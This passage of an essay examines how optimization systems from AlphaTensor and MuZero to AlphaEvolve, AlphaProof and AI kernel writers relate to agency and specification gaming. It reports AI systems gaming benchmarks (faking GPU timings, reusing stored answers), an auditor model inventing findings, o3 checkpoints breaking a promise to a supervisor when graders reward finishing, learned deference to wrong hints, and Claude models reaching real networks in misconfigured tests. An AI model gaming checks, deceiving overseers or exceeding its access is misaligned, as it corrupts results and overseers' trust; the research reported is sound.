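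Branwen mainly argues that tools will tend to become agents because agents are worth more. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step. It can also become more capable, since it learns from the results of its own actions and can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. Commenters on Karnofsky's objection made a similar point about speed and ability, citing self-driving cars, trading programs, autopilots and pacemakers.

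Karnofsky had considered a related argument, that developers would build agents to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone who did this would be ignoring the ordinary rule that a computer should not act in the world until people are very sure it will help, and that the right response would be security measures to stop such launches. This reply addresses a reckless launch better than it addresses gradual automation, in which each step may look safe and save money.

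Rate control shows how strong the pressure to skip human approval can be. A ten-minute video at 30 frames per second has 18,000 frames, so a person who took 5 seconds to approve each QP would need 25 hours. No company would pay for that to reduce bitrate by 4%. The person would also add little, because the right QP for one frame depends on hundreds of other frames.

Before MuZero, libvpx's hand-written rate control already chose every quantization parameter (QP) automatically, and nobody called it an agent. DeepMind replaced it with a controller that had learned its policy, so MuZero didn't take the job over from people. Video encoders had to make these choices without human approval long before anyone applied reinforcement learning to video compression.

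The need for speed also made MuZero-RC less like an agent in one respect. The team dropped the tree search because that was the easiest way to make the system act quickly. It acts without supervision, which fits Branwen's prediction of more autonomy, but it no longer plans by simulating the future.

Google later let MuZero influence some of the encoder's other decisions, which fits the argument better. Once a system does well at one decision, it is natural to give it related ones.

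It makes sense to keep people involved with AlphaTensor and AlphaDev. Reviewers needed to examine AlphaDev's sorting routines only once, so even a slow review adds almost no work per use. MuZero-RC makes new choices for every video, so reviewing them would take as much work each time. Whether human review is practical therefore depends more on how often a system makes new decisions than on how well it plans.

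Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* responds to the economic argument by proposing that bounded services can meet much of the demand for automation. Each service does a particular task with limited time and resources, and people can combine many of them without building one agent that pursues broad, long-term goals. The automation needed for speed doesn't require an open-ended goal.

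Rate control is a good example of such a service. The controller receives statistics, returns a QP and is finished when the video ends. People supervise it by comparing its results with libvpx's on thousands of clips and adding rules for slideshows, and they don't need to approve each frame. libvpx's interface for outside controllers also lets the encoder choose the QP itself, so a company can remove the controller and still compress videos.

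Drexler's reply is less convincing for work that is hard to define in advance. A service needs a task that someone can write down and a way to tell whether the result is good. Video engineers had both for rate control, although even they had left out slideshows. A company that wants software to run a project or deal with unexpected problems has neither, and it faces much stronger pressure to give a system a broad goal and let it act.

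## What changes when a move can be a whole program?

Specification gaming means scoring well by the written rule while missing its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The score was the height of the red block's bottom face once the arm had let go. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without any stacking.

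An arm with the same flawed score that could only slide blocks along the table could not have exploited the flaw. A search can exploit a flaw in its score only if its moves can reach it and the search can find it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. A score that worked well for years can therefore fail when someone improves the search or allows more moves.

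| Move | What it can change | Flaws within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Three lists of small integers (AlphaTensor) | The remaining tensor | Schemes with few multiplications that run slowly |
| One permitted instruction (AlphaDev) | Registers and the task's own memory | Input orderings that the tests leave out |
| A QP (MuZero-RC) | The compression of one frame | Differences between PSNR and what viewers notice |
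| Arbitrary code | Anything the computer lets the program read or write | All of these kinds, plus the tests, the stored answers and the clock |

The last row differs from the others because the player can now change the score directly. Task designers usually assume that the player can't affect the scoring. Krakovna and colleagues note that this assumption holds in a sealed simulator but not in the real world, where every score has a physical form, such as a number in a computer's memory.

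### Circuits that used the laboratory

Restricting a search to narrow moves protects a score less well when the score is measured on real equipment, because a move can have physical effects that the rules don't include. Two experiments with electronic circuits showed this long before language models could write code.

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire by loading a list of bits. The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using a 10 × 10 corner of cells, described by 1,800 bits. The circuit had no clock, and each cell reacted within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times too fast to time the tones directly.

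Thompson started with 50 random lists of bits. The computer loaded each list into the chip, played ten half-second tones and measured how much the average output differed between the two frequencies. It kept the best list and bred 49 new ones by combining good lists and flipping two or three bits in each. After about 4,100 generations the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

The final circuit used only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected they acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling with their neighbors. When he loaded the same bits into a different corner of the same chip, the score fell by about 7%. The circuit began to make mistakes when the chip was several degrees warmer or cooler than during the experiment.

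This circuit did what Thompson wanted, so it is an unplanned solution rather than a case of specification gaming. But along the way, the search got stuck on useless circuits that just copied the input to the output, because small measurement effects gave them some credit. Thompson adjusted two constants in the score so that copying earned nothing.

Bird and Layzell report a clearer failure in *The Evolved Radio*. Layzell wanted ten transistors, joined by programmable switches, to oscillate 25,000 times a second. Transistors rarely start to oscillate by chance, so the score also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Layzell foresaw one loophole, the 50 Hz hum of the electricity supply, and gave no frequency points for anything below 60 Hz.

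Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. But some high-scoring circuits amplified radio signals from nearby computers instead of oscillating stably, with tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of each measurement to earn a good score. Other circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, and some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

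The moves in this experiment only set switches, and nobody had listed receiving radio signals among their possible effects. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because people have to program every way in which a simulated circuit can interact with its surroundings. AlphaTensor's basic game has the same protection against unforeseen effects, but its speed bonus and AlphaDev's use of running times weaken it.

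*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects many more such anecdotes from researchers, including some about evolved solutions that revealed unknown bugs. Most of those searches changed numbers, bits or small structures. Language models made it practical to search over ordinary source code.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, a DeepMind system from 2023, asked a language model to rewrite one short function in the programming language Python, ran each version, and kept those that scored well. The function could describe how to construct a mathematical object, so the search looked for a recipe instead of the object itself. AlphaEvolve extends this to whole files in any programming language. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two:

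| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it changes | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Samples from language models | Millions | Thousands |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

A person starts AlphaEvolve with a complete program and an evaluation function. The program can be very crude, and markers show which parts the system may change. The evaluation function takes a program's result and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. For example, if the task is to find the largest graph (a network of points and lines) with some property, the evaluation function runs the program to get a graph, checks that it has the property, and returns its size.

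AlphaEvolve then repeats this loop:

1. It picks a program to improve from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, instructions and any background the person has supplied, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model proposes an edit by naming lines to find and lines to put in their place. It can also rewrite the code completely.
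4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluation function on the new program.
5. It stores the program and its scores in the database.

The original version used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one for most proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. A person can save computation by ordering the tests from easy to hard, so that a bad program fails early.

A database that kept only the top scorers would soon fill with near copies of one program. AlphaEvolve's database borrows from two older methods that prevent this. One sorts programs into categories, for example by length, and keeps the best in each. The other divides the population into separate "islands" that develop mostly on their own. A slow program that uses an unusual idea can then survive long enough for a later edit to make it fast.

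In the earlier games' terms, the prompt is the state, an edit is a move, and the evaluation function gives the score. There is no tree search or value network. The language model proposes moves much as a policy network does, but it learned to write code before anyone defined the task.

People still decide what counts as a good result, where the search starts and which lines of code it may change, but they no longer specify the form of the solution. AlphaDev could use only a few kinds of instruction, while AlphaEvolve can use any instruction, library or algorithm its language model has learned, within the marked part of the file.

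### A search that writes searches

For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve rewrite a search program rather than produce a list of multiplications directly. They supplied an ordinary numerical search, which starts from random numbers and gradually adjusts them until the rank-one terms nearly add up to the matrix multiplication tensor. The evaluation function ran each version of the program from several random starting points and scored it on the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number.

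In one example, the improved program took 15 successive edits. The edits added random noise to help the search escape dead ends, a penalty for very large numbers, and a term that pulls every entry toward a whole or half number.

That last term helps because the evaluation function rounds every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer so that the final scheme is exact. AlphaTensor's moves allowed only whole numbers from −2 to 2. AlphaEvolve's programs can try any number, including complex ones. People still limited which values the final scheme could contain, but they did so in the scoring, and less strictly.

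| Product | Fewest multiplications known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 by 3 × 3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 8 | 98 | 96 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 93 | 93 |

AlphaEvolve reduced the number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes in all. Three of the schemes in the table, those with 63, 48 and 96 multiplications, use complex numbers but also give exact results for ordinary matrices. The scheme with 48 was the first in 56 years to improve on Strassen's 49 for complex matrices. It saves about 12% of the multiplications over the six rounds of recursion that a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs.

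Demski and Garrabrant warn that a search can find other optimizers. Here it always does, because every candidate is an optimizer. These optimizers are fairly harmless, since each one's goal is a formula in code that people can read, and its only output is a list of numbers. But they show how much more a program can contain than a move in AlphaTensor's game can.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres to touch a central sphere without overlapping, one more than the previous record. For many problems it again evolved search programs, giving each one a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested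 most of the problems behind these discoveries and advised on how to turn them into inputs for AlphaEvolve.

### Programs with a narrow job

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems, and there people limited what the programs could affect. One program helps Borg, Google's system for assigning jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory may still have free processors that no job can use. AlphaEvolve wrote a short function to rank the machines for each job. With c as the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m as the share of its free memory, the function is

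score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

If a job would take half of a machine's free processor capacity and half of its free memory, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would take 80% of the free processor capacity and 20% of the free memory, the score is −(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 4) = −5.25. The function therefore gives higher scores to machines on which the job uses up both resources evenly, so less of one resource sits unused because the other has run out.

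Google tested the function in a simulator, then on recent data that the search had not used, and then measured the result across its data centers. The function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. It can't send a job to an unsuitable machine, because Borg first lists the machines that can run the job and the function only ranks them. Novikov and colleagues write that Google preferred the function to deep reinforcement learning partly because engineers can read code, debug it and predict what it will do. All three are harder with a neural network like MuZero-RC's.

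The other three uses had different safeguards:

| Task | Result | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Choose how to cut up large matrices in Gemini's training code | That code ran 23% faster on average, and training took 1% less time | The choice can't change the mathematical operation, and half of the matrix shapes were kept for testing |
| Simplify an arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Removed unnecessary bits | Formal design checks and review by the chip's designers |
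| Speed up FlashAttention, a central calculation in language models | 32% faster | Random tests during the search, then experts confirmed the result for all inputs |

Google's standard design tools found the circuit saving on their own at a later stage, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. In the FlashAttention task, the system could edit the calculation itself, and Google no longer trusted the final version on the basis of random tests alone.

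### What followed

Other groups soon built open versions of the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, using models that anyone can download. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several more open versions, along with new uses of AlphaEvolve itself. In complexity theory, for example, AlphaEvolve helped prove that even approximate solutions to certain problems are hard to compute. By May 2026, engineers had applied it to encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. Google Cloud offers the system to businesses for problems such as planning delivery routes and modeling financial risk.

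Tasks are still hard to specify when a move can be a whole program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting their scores before the system moved toward valid solutions. A short list of moves excludes most bad solutions without anyone having to think about them. If moves can be arbitrary code, the evaluation function has to exclude those solutions, and a person may learn that a rule is missing only when a program breaks it.

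### GPU code that only looked fast

Programs for graphics processors, called kernels, are an obvious target for this kind of search, because AI companies run them constantly and few engineers can write them well. Each of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, is to write a kernel that does the same calculation as ordinary code written with the PyTorch software library, but faster. A kernel passes if its output is close enough to the PyTorch code's on test inputs, and its speed-up is the PyTorch code's running time divided by its own.

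In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels in CUDA, the programming platform for Nvidia's chips. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, used several language models to translate each task into CUDA, then improved the working kernels by evolution. They gave the models up to five earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and had them generate new ones. The team reported that 186 kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times. A few had much larger speed-ups, including one that was supposedly 381 times as fast.

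Outside researchers could not reproduce the claimed speed-ups. Within days, Sakana said that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes the company's apology. Sakana's engineers had missed this flaw even though they already knew of a similar one and had thrown out some early results because kernels had reused answers from a previous PyTorch run.

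The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of the real gains. Its updated system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks, but this fell to 1.49 when the tasks with loopholes were removed. Some of the false speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times, and a few results that large can dominate an average. If nine kernels run 1.4 times as fast and a tenth appears to run 100 times as fast, the average is about 11, but the median is still 1.4.

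Other teams found further flaws in KernelBench, and most were simple to repair once someone had noticed them:

| Flaw | How a kernel could benefit | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's answer was still in memory when the kernel ran | Do part of the work, or none, and leave the old answer in place | Run the kernel before PyTorch |
| The clock followed only one queue of work on the chip | Do the work in another queue | Wait for every queue before stopping the clock |
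| The test repeated the same inputs | Store the answer and return it again | Change the inputs between runs |
| Each task had only one input size | Work for that size alone | Test several sizes and starting values |
| Some tasks took only millionths of a second | Gain from fixed start-up costs instead of faster calculation | Make the tasks larger |

*Kevin* (2025), which trained a language model on KernelBench, made the first of these fixes, and *CUDA-L1* (2025) made the second. *KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's developers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes the change in task size. The developers enlarged one very short task until it took about 530 times as long, and aimed for 1 to 15 milliseconds per task.

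Some tasks were themselves flawed. One kind applied softmax, an operation that turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, and then took their average. The average is always 1/n, so a kernel can ignore the input and output that constant. Such a kernel is correct for every input and uses a real mathematical shortcut, but its speed doesn't measure how well the system writes GPU code.

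### New flaws after the repairs

The later benchmarks expected kernels to exploit their scoring and looked for it. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, after automatic checks and a review of the code by language models. The most common problems were:

| Problem | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
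| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Doing work where the clock did not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning stored answers | 67 | 1.6% |

The largest group shows how unclear the distinction can be. A test has to allow small differences, because two correct programs can round numbers differently. A kernel that uses 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones may stay within that allowance. An engineer might welcome that in one application and reject it in another, but the test doesn't distinguish between the two cases. There is no such ambiguity about replacing the timing functions, which no move in the three earlier games could do.

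*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used a fairer PyTorch baseline and added hidden tests, but an audit by two language models working independently still confirmed six kernels whose results came from gaming the benchmark. The problem is at least as hard in open competitions. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues studied a competition with public evaluation code and found exploits ranging from manipulated timers to physically impossible scores.

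A language model can also serve as an early filter, but it makes too many mistakes to replace running the code. The three models that Lange and colleagues tuned for this job judged between 73% and 82% of kernels correctly, depending on the type of error.

Changing the score can make false results less profitable. Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues (2026), in *KernelFoundry*, give a correct kernel

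0.5 + 0.5 × min(1, speed-up ÷ 2)

so nothing above a twofold speed-up earns extra points. An honest kernel with a speed-up of 1.5 gets 0.875. A false speed-up of 100 gets 1, the same as a true speed-up of 2. The cap removes the reward for absurd claims, but the false kernel still beats the honest one and the search will still build on it.

### Can a better verifier restore the bound?

One reply is that these problems come from weak checks, not from allowing whole programs as moves. If a verifier accepts only correct answers, a search can use any program to find them. AlphaEvolve's matrix schemes support this view. The evolved program output a list of numbers, and we can check whether the rank-one terms add up to the tensor regardless of how the program found them. Similarly, a computer can check in exact arithmetic that none of the 175,528 pairs among the 593 spheres overlap.

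Formal proofs work the same way. A proof checker such as Lean checks each step, regardless of where the proof came from. People still have to check that the theorem is the one they care about, since a valid proof of the wrong theorem also passes. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* concludes that a mathematical result needs either a proof a computer can confirm or an expert to check it.

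Testing a sample of inputs is much weaker than testing them all. AlphaDev could test every ordering of a few numbers, but a kernel that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. A kernel that is wrong for one input in 1,000 will pass 100 random tests about 90% of the time. Searching makes this worse, because it tries thousands of programs and keeps the ones that pass. Hidden tests and varied inputs help a lot, but they cover only the kinds of variation that someone thought to include. In 1996, Thompson likewise proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures, and warned that no set of chips could cover every combination of conditions.

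Nobody can prove a running time the way they can prove a tensor identity, but the physical limits of the hardware set a minimum. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates that multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 can do at most 990 trillion a second with 16-bit numbers, so any time below 0.138 milliseconds is suspicious. This check catches only extreme claims, and would miss a kernel that takes 0.3 milliseconds but is reported to take 0.2.

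Even this limit assumes the operation count of the schoolbook method. One round of a scheme for 4 × 4 blocks that uses 49 block products instead of 64 would lower the limit to about 0.106 milliseconds if the extra additions took no time. They do take time, so the schoolbook limit is still a good warning sign, but a check that rejected everything below it could in principle reject the kind of discovery AlphaTensor was built to make.

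The reply therefore holds for exact checks but is too optimistic about the rest. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that new exploits appear after each repair and are often harder to detect, and it recommends that people inspect any kernel that scores very high. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), which proposes a precise language for specifying what a kernel must do, also says that its framework does not eliminate the problem. The repairs are still worth making because they turned a reported average of 3.13 into a believable 1.49, which is a useful gain for code that runs all day.

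Exact checks also have the advantage that someone can copy a result, such as a matrix scheme, to another computer and check it there, where the program that found it can't interfere. A timing has to involve the machine that runs the program, so the evaluator must prevent the program from interfering with the clock. *CANN Bench* (2026) includes such defenses in the task's specification. It gives credit for speed only if the evaluator can confirm the output and trace the measured time to the submitted kernel.

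## What changes when a model helps write the task or acts on live computers?

In February 2022, when MuZero had just begun to compress YouTube videos, DeepMind announced that it aimed to develop a single algorithm that could optimize thousands of real-world systems. The same algorithm can be reused across problems, but people have to write a new game for each one. If each game took a team six months, 2,000 systems would take 1,000 team-years.

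A model could do some of this writing. The risk depends on which part it writes, because a flawed practice problem does much less damage than a flawed score.

### Proofs as games

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems, goes part of the way. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, describe a descendant of AlphaZero that plays inside the proof checker Lean. Some of the people behind MuZero and MuZero-RC also worked on it. The formulation is short:

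- State: the facts available so far and the goals that still need a proof.
- Move: one proof step, written as a line of Lean text called a tactic.
- Effect: Lean carries out the step and shows what remains, or rejects it.
- Score: −1 for each step, as in TensorGame.
- End: the game stops when no goals remain or the player runs out of time.

Suppose the theorem is that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One move splits the goal into two cases, even n and odd n. If n = 2k, then n² + n = 2(2k² + k), which is even. If n = 2k + 1, then n² + n = 2(2k + 1)(k + 1), which is also even. Lean checks each step, so a bad move can waste time but can't become part of a finished proof.

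The rules of the game stay the same for every theorem, and only the starting position changes. A new mathematical problem therefore needs only a statement in Lean, which a language model can write.

### Eighty million translated problems

Most mathematical problems exist only in ordinary language. AlphaProof's team used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about 1 million of them into about 80 million Lean statements, according to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper. AlphaProof then learned by trying to prove or disprove these statements.

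For the hardest problems, AlphaProof does some of its learning after it receives the problem. A model generates many variants, and AlphaProof trains on them until it can solve the original. For example, a variant might restrict a claim about all whole numbers to even ones, or add an assumption that makes the proof easier.

Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the competition's hardest. People translated the olympiad problems into Lean by hand. They had also chosen the proof checker, the scoring rule and the collection of problems that the model translated.

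Translating the contest problems by hand made sense because a translation mistake can make a true claim false. For example, (a − b) + b = a is true for all integers a and b. But if a translator declares a and b to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the claim becomes false in Lean, where subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. In that case 3 − 5 is 0, so (3 − 5) + 5 is 5, not 3.

This mistake hardly matters in training. AlphaProof can disprove the altered claim, and the valid disproof gives it some practice with natural numbers. Practice statements need to be varied and suitably difficult, but they don't have to match the original problems. A translation with contradictory assumptions is less useful, because anything can be proved trivially from a contradiction, but it only wastes computing time.

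The same mistake would ruin a result that someone cares about, because a valid proof of a mistranslated conjecture leaves the real one open.

According to DAIR.AI's summary, the translator succeeds 60% of the time on a single attempt. If that rate held for the training set, about 32 million of the 80 million statements would differ from their originals, but the training evidently worked anyway. At the same rate, the chance of translating all six olympiad problems correctly would be about 5%.

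### A model as the judge

AlphaProof's translator writes problems, but Lean checks whether the player has solved them. Many tasks have no equivalent checker, and developers sometimes use a language model to score the attempts as well as write the tasks. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes how this can go wrong and what made it work better.

The goal was to train an auditor, a model that questions another model to find out whether it behaves in harmful or unintended ways. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. It practiced on target models that had been given hidden behaviors through instructions in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation. In each game, the auditor probed a target over many messages and reported what it found.

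The researchers first tried to score each investigation separately. One version rewarded the auditor for how concerning the target's behavior looked, and another gave all-or-nothing credit on targets with a planted behavior. The auditor gamed both by learning to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Exaggerating is an easy way to make behavior look more concerning, just as flipping the red Lego block was an easy way to raise its bottom face.

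They then had a judge model compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and reward the better one. This proved more robust. Because the target is shared, an easy one doesn't favor either investigation, whereas Laterre and colleagues' packing program had to compare results on different boxes.

A further problem was false alarms. An auditor that trains only on targets with something to hide has little reason ever to report that a model is fine. Rosu and Wang therefore mixed in targets with no planted behavior, and found this necessary to keep false alarms rare. In the best version, these made up half of the training. The auditor improved steadily over three passes through the training data:

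| Measure | Haiku 4.5 after training | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism of the investigation | 14.0 | 13.1 |

Haiku's realism score rose from 4.6 during training, although no reward targeted it separately. Its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%. The trained auditor also did well on harder targets whose hidden behavior came from training instead of a prompt.

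To see what the auditor had learned, the researchers had a small model summarize the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts, then grouped the summaries into 14 types. Models did much of the scoring and some of the reading, but people decided what the judge should compare and how many innocent targets to include, and they replaced the two rewards that failed. The result is good evidence that a model can supply thousands of individual scores, but much weaker evidence that a model could choose the scoring rule.

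Tests that a model writes for its own code have a related weakness. Suppose a model writes code to find the median of a list, but wrongly takes the lower of the two middle numbers when the list's length is even. For 1, 2, 3, 10, the code returns 2 instead of 2.5. If the same model writes the tests, it may well give 2 as the correct answer, and the code passes.

### Habits that the score does not mention

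A model can learn something nobody intended even when its score is correct. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) explain this with an equation from evolutionary biology, where a trait can spread because it tends to occur together with a useful one.

Let s measure some trait of an answer, such as whether it agrees with a hint from the user (1 if it does, 0 if not). Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that one can see in the answer itself,

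change in the average of s = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait gain probability more than answers without it. The reward doesn't appear in the equation. It matters only through its effect on ω.

Here is one training step on multiple-choice questions with hints that are usually right. The reward depends only on correctness, and the figures are invented:

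| Answer | Share before | ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with the hint | 40% | 1.2 | 48% |
| Correct, disagrees | 10% | 1.2 | 12% |
| Wrong, agrees with the hint | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Wrong, disagrees | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

Agreement with the hint rises from 50% to 56%, although training treats all correct answers alike.

Soubki and colleagues ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. A typical question asked for (36 + 22) × 6, listed four choices and said that another person had suggested one of them. This hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Each run had 100 training steps, and in each step the model answered 16 new questions eight times each. They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints.

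Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. A random guess among four answers is right only 25% of the time, so a hint that is right half the time is useful to a model that is bad at arithmetic. The equation's predictions closely matched the measured changes. Although people had written a perfectly accurate score, the model still learned from the training questions to defer to the user.

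### Why variety might favor pleasing the grader

The habit of following hints helps only on tasks that contain them. If a model trains on many tasks, habits that work on all of them have an advantage, because every task reinforces them. One such habit is to work out what the grader (the automated process that scores answers) rewards and then provide it.

To estimate roughly how large the advantage could be, suppose there are 100 training steps, and each step that uses a strategy successfully multiplies that strategy's weight by 1.1. Each task has its own trick that works only on that task. Pleasing the grader works on every task but starts out 1,000 times rarer.

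| Training | Growth of each trick | Growth of pleasing the grader | Pleasing the grader compared with each trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, 100 steps | about 13,800 times | about 13,800 times | still 1,000 times rarer |
| Ten tasks, 10 steps each | about 2.6 times | about 13,800 times | about 5 times as common |

Both rows use the same amount of training. The calculation assumes that both strategies work equally well and that practice on one task carries over fully to the others, which unrealistically favors the general strategy.

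The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety in training can make up for a very low starting probability of reasoning about reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

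This predicts a tendency, and other things also affect what a model learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 task sequences and tested them in more than 250 new environments. They write that researchers still lack a principled understanding of how an agent's training history determines its behavior in new settings.

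### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model that pleases its grader and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what models believe about their graders to tell the two apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, used copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of training, called checkpoints. The training run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

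Simply telling a model what its grader prefers would be unreliable, because a capable model may suspect a test. The team instead trained each checkpoint further on invented articles, papers and textbooks written as if certain claims were true. They made two copies of each:

- One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, while another authority, such as the user, prefers ordinary loops.
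- The other copy learned the reverse.

The grader gap is how often the first copy uses list comprehensions minus how often the second does. If the rates are 70% and 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model with only a general tendency to use list comprehensions would use them equally often in both copies, so its gap would be zero. The gap would be negative for a model that followed the user.

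Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favor tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. Training apparently made the model more sensitive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

The team's longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a test with more at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The documents described graders who reward finishing the task and leaders at OpenAI who want honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of runs, out of about 300, in which the model broke its promise:

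| Checkpoint | Believes graders reward finishing the task | Believes graders reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of these documents, so the documents did not make it more dishonest. They show that its honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted. This is worrying even in the column with only 9% broken promises, because the good behavior might disappear once nobody is grading.

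The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers knew. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward. That version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, and did not replicate the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that this kind of training need not produce reward-seeking. The o3 study also doesn't test the prediction about variety, since it follows a single training run and doesn't compare varied with narrow training.

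AlphaTensor also trained on many different tensors, but they all shared one scoring rule, and the strategy that works across them is to clear tensors in few moves, which is what the team wanted. Its value network explicitly predicts the score, so in one sense the score is all AlphaTensor optimizes for, but it has no way to distinguish what the grader wants from what anyone else wants.

A language model can distinguish what the user asks for from what the grader rewards, because its input may describe both. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of text described a grader that rewards even ones. A late o3 checkpoint reasoned about the conflict and answered 4. TensorGame's state contains only tensors and a move count, so it cannot include a description of the grader.

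### Simulations with a real internet connection

Language models can also misjudge which environment they are in. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models entered real organizations' computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a secret piece of text in a fictional scenario and was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. But an outside partner's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake.

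The prompt described a sealed game, but the computers allowed many more moves. TensorGame can't have this mismatch because its only moves are subtractions, which can't open a network connection. That limit holds regardless of how AlphaTensor represents the game. In the security tests, once the configuration had failed, the main protection left was the model's judgment about where it was and what it was allowed to do.

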